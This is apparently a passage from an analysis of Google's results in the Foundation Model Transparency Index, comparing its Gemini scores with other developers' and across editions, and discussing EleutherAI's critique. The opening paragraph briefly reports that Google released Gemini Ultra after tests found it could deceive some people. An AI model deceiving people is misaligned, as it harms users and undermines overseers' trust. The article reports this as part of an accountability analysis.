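These checks are sensible, and the extra tests suggest that the reviews had some effect. But Google did not disclose its rule for acting on the results, including what rate of policy violations would be too high, how many hacking challenges Ultra would have had to solve before Google held it back, or who had the authority to refuse a launch. Google released Ultra after finding that it could deceive some people some of the time. Its reasons for judging that risk acceptable may have been good, but it did not publish them.

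## How the report compares with other developers' reports and with Google's other years

Like most of the developers, Google left out its rule for release decisions. Only four of the 14 earned that point: Anthropic, the startups AI21 Labs and Aleph Alpha, and the group behind StarCoder. Other gaps in Google's report were much rarer among its competitors.

| Developer and model | Upstream (of 32) | Model (of 33) | Downstream (of 35) | Total |
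|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow (StarCoder) | 32 | 25 | 28 | 85 |
| AI21 Labs (Jurassic-2) | 21 | 25 | 29 | 75 |
| Aleph Alpha (Luminous Supreme) | 21 | 25 | 29 | 75 |
| IBM (Granite) | 22 | 22 | 20 | 64 |
| Microsoft (Phi-2) | 20 | 18 | 24 | 62 |
| Meta (Llama 2) | 15 | 25 | 20 | 60 |
| Stability AI (Stable Video Diffusion) | 17 | 16 | 25 | 58 |
| Writer (Palmyra-X) | 20 | 17 | 19 | 56 |
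| Mistral (Mistral 7B) | 15 | 19 | 21 | 55 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3) | 7 | 21 | 23 | 51 |
| OpenAI (GPT-4) | 7 | 20 | 22 | 49 |
| **Google (Gemini 1.0 Ultra API)** | **6** | **18** | **23** | **47** |
| Amazon (Titan Text Express) | 3 | 19 | 19 | 41 |
| Adept (Fuyu-8B) | 1 | 14 | 18 | 33 |
| Mean | 14.8 | 20.3 | 22.9 | 57.9 |

### Where Google fell behind

Google scored 10.9 points below the mean overall. It was 8.8 points below the mean on the upstream indicators and 2.3 below on the model indicators. On the downstream indicators, it was very slightly above the mean and tied with Anthropic for sixth place.

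Training data accounts for 3.4 points of the upstream gap, computing for 2.6, data labor for 1.5, and privacy and copyright mitigations for 1.0. These figures and the other calculations in this section come from the published score tables. The points for curating data, filtering harmful content, and data augmentation each went to nine of the 14 developers. Google left all three blank, although its technical report touches on each of them.

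Google's decision to keep the model's weights (the values of its parameters) private does not explain the upstream gap. Eight of the 14 developers, including Google, kept their weights private, and their upstream scores fall into two groups. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha, IBM and Writer earned between 20 and 22 points each, while Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI earned between 3 and 7. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were competing to build the most capable model, so they probably had more to lose by revealing their data or the scale of their training. That explanation works less well for Amazon, whose Titan model was not among the leaders.

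### Old information and new

New information accounts for the whole gap between Google's score and the average. Developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Google did so on three indicators and earned a point for each. Without the points for new information, Google would have scored 44 and the average developer 43.7.

Google had published about as much as the average developer before the process began, but it fell behind because other developers used the form to publish more.

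Across the 14 reports, Bommasani and colleagues counted 28 pieces of new information on data labor, 24 on computing, 18 on training data and 16 on methods, or about six per developer. Google gave none on any of these upstream topics. AI21 Labs, by contrast, disclosed that building its model caused 200 to 300 tonnes of carbon emissions, and Aleph Alpha disclosed that all its data workers were its own employees in Germany.

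Developers varied widely around these averages. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer earned about half their points from new information, whereas OpenAI changed only one answer and still finished two points ahead of Google. Some of the new information also took little effort to provide, such as a statement that the company used no outside data workers. Google could not truthfully have made that statement.

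### Compared with OpenAI and Anthropic

Google scored 47, close to OpenAI's 49 and Anthropic's 51, but the three companies did not disclose the same information. Google's results differed from OpenAI's on 24 of the 100 indicators, and from Anthropic's also on 24.

Google earned seven points that both rivals missed:

- the model's architecture
- its components
- the use of human labor to produce data
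- outside evaluation of mitigations
- how outsiders can get access to usage data
- government inquiries about the model
- redress for people harmed

Both rivals earned eight points that Google missed:

- curation of the training data
- privacy mitigations in that data
- a description of the model's limitations
- outside evaluation of its capabilities
- outside evaluation of its risks
- a demonstration of mitigations
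- the process of releasing the model
- how the usage policy and the model behavior policy work together

The second list would be more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a model. Google's lead on architecture is also weaker than it looks, because it named the wrong type of Transformer.

The point Google most clearly should have earned was for describing its model's limitations. Of the 14 developers, only Google and Mistral missed it. Even Adept, which finished last with 33 points, had described what its model could not do. Google had suitable findings in its own technical report, so it probably missed the point more because it chose a poor answer than because it wanted secrecy.

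Google did better on tests for intentional harm, earning a point that only Anthropic, IBM and the StarCoder group also earned. OpenAI missed that point but earned a separate one for making such tests repeatable by outsiders, which Google did not earn. A developer can therefore get credit for a repeatable test without getting credit for the test itself, which makes small differences in the risk scores hard to interpret.

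Google's report most resembles Amazon's. The two companies got the same result on 82 indicators, the most Google had in common with any developer. Both sell models through a large cloud platform and disclosed much more about the terms of sale than about how they built their models.

### From PaLM 2 to Gemini

In October 2023 the index team gave Google 40 points for PaLM 2, the model that preceded Gemini, slightly above that year's average of 37. Seven months later Google had gained seven points but was well below the average, because the eight developers scored in both editions had gained an average of 19. Google's gain was the smallest among the five of those developers that had entered a new model.

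Google's score rose by two points each on data labor and usage policy, and by one point each on model basics, access, risks, feedback and impact. It fell by one point on distribution and by two on training data, from 2 of 10 to zero.

Bommasani and colleagues compare the editions by topic, not by indicator, so they do not show which two points Google lost on data. The scoring standards did not change, so the loss is probably due at least partly to the researchers asking developers for information instead of searching for it themselves. If they had searched the Gemini technical report as they had searched Google's documents on PaLM 2, they would probably have found enough to award one or two points for data.

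The new method did not necessarily lower a company's score. OpenAI and Meta entered the same models as in 2023 and kept the same data scores, two points for OpenAI and four for Meta. Some of the apparent decline in Google's openness about data therefore probably reflects how thoroughly it filled in the form.

### What the score measures

One of the most detailed criticisms of the index came from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that releases open language models. In a 2023 response to the first edition, Nathan Lambert and three co-authors argued that the index mostly measures how well a company documents a commercial product. They had a stake in the scores because they had worked on the open model BLOOMZ or belonged to institutions that had. They thought the index team had scored BLOOMZ unfairly and calculated that it deserved 85%.

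Google's results fit the argument, since it earned about half its points on downstream indicators, many of them with policies written for a whole cloud platform. EleutherAI also objected that releasing the weights and the training data, which researchers consider basic to transparency, is worth only three points out of 100. Google earned none of these three points, but they are a small part of the 53 it missed.

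The index team replied that a developer who releases a model's weights can score on six indicators, including those for tracking versions and announcing when an old version will be withdrawn. EleutherAI answered that OpenAI had earned five of the six for GPT-4 without releasing its weights. Google earned four for Ultra, also without releasing the weights, so the criticism still held in 2024 because a company could earn most of the six by running a well-documented paid service.

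The 2024 results gave less support to other parts of the critique. Lambert and his co-authors predicted that a public checklist would favor large companies, which can hire people to write documents for it, and thought the questions on energy and carbon would penalize small companies that rent their computing. But AI21 Labs tripled its score from 25 to 75 with the same model, and four startups earned both the energy and the carbon points, while Google, which had far more staff and owned its chips, earned neither.

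AI21's rise supports the worry that the score depends on how hard a company works at the form. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* confirms that companies score considerably higher when they prepare their own reports and engage more with the Index's team. This is not necessarily a fault if the extra work makes useful facts public, as it did with AI21's figure for carbon emissions. But a low score can come from either secrecy or lack of effort, and Google's report contains signs of both.

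EleutherAI was right about the searching. The first edition's researchers had marked BLOOMZ as not disclosing who owned its computing hardware, although the paper on the model named the owner. Asking developers for the information largely solved that problem, but it also meant that Google missed out on points it did not claim.

Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge other limits, including that some developers reported giving customers much better information than they can publish. If Google was one of them, an approved Vertex AI customer may have known much more about Ultra than the form contains. That would not help an author whose book might be in the training data, or a researcher with no contract. Letting developers choose their flagship model and rounding generously both tend to raise scores, so neither can explain why Google's was low.

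### Gemini 2.5 and the 2025 edition

Google again prepared its own report for the edition of December 2025, this time on Gemini 2.5, and scored 41.

| Edition | Google's model | Google's score | Mean score | Developers scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | PaLM 2 | 40 | 37 | 10 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra API | 47 | 58 | 14 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 41 | 13 |

Google rose from twelfth place to fifth even though its score fell. Between the two editions, OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta lost 29 and Mistral lost 37. The lower average also reflects a change in which companies were scored. The team scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney shared last place with 14 points each.

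The team substantially rewrote the questions for 2025, so the fall from 47 to 41 does not measure how much less Google disclosed. Twelve of the 34 upstream indicators now concern how a company acquired its training data, with separate questions for public data, licensed data, user data, data that people created for the purpose, and synthetic data. For each method, the company has to name its five main sources. A vague list such as "web documents, books, code" would have lost Google the single point for data sources in 2024, but could lose it several points in 2025. The questions on computing changed much less, so comparing years is safer there.

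One of the new questions in the 2025 edition covers how a company tells users that it trains models on their data. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* for that edition, Google answers that the Gemini app's settings link to a privacy page, and that the guides to Gemini for Google Cloud state whether Google trains on customers' data. The index's guidance accepts a link as notice, though many people will never open the settings page. The answer covers both the chatbot and the cloud service, whereas Google's 2024 report covered only the cloud version, so the answer is more relevant to an ordinary Gemini user than most of the 2024 report.

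Google's disclosures still resembled Amazon's in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which identifies the two companies as one of two pairs with especially similar practices. The other pair is Anthropic and OpenAI. The paper also discloses that Kevin Klyman, an author of both the 2024 and 2025 editions, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team had finalized the scores by then, he did no further work on the project, and Rishi Bommasani independently reviewed his contributions.

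Google was slower to document Gemini 2.5 Pro than Gemini 1.0. It released the model in late March 2025 without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that critics considered this a breach of the company's 2023 promise to the White House to publish reports on major new models.

Google, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. The index team suggests that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. Google's three scores, all between 40 and 47, are consistent with that explanation. IBM scored 95 in 2025, so a large company could answer nearly all the questions if it chose to. The team does not expect market pressure to improve disclosure on many of the most opaque topics, and suggests that policymakers consider intervening.
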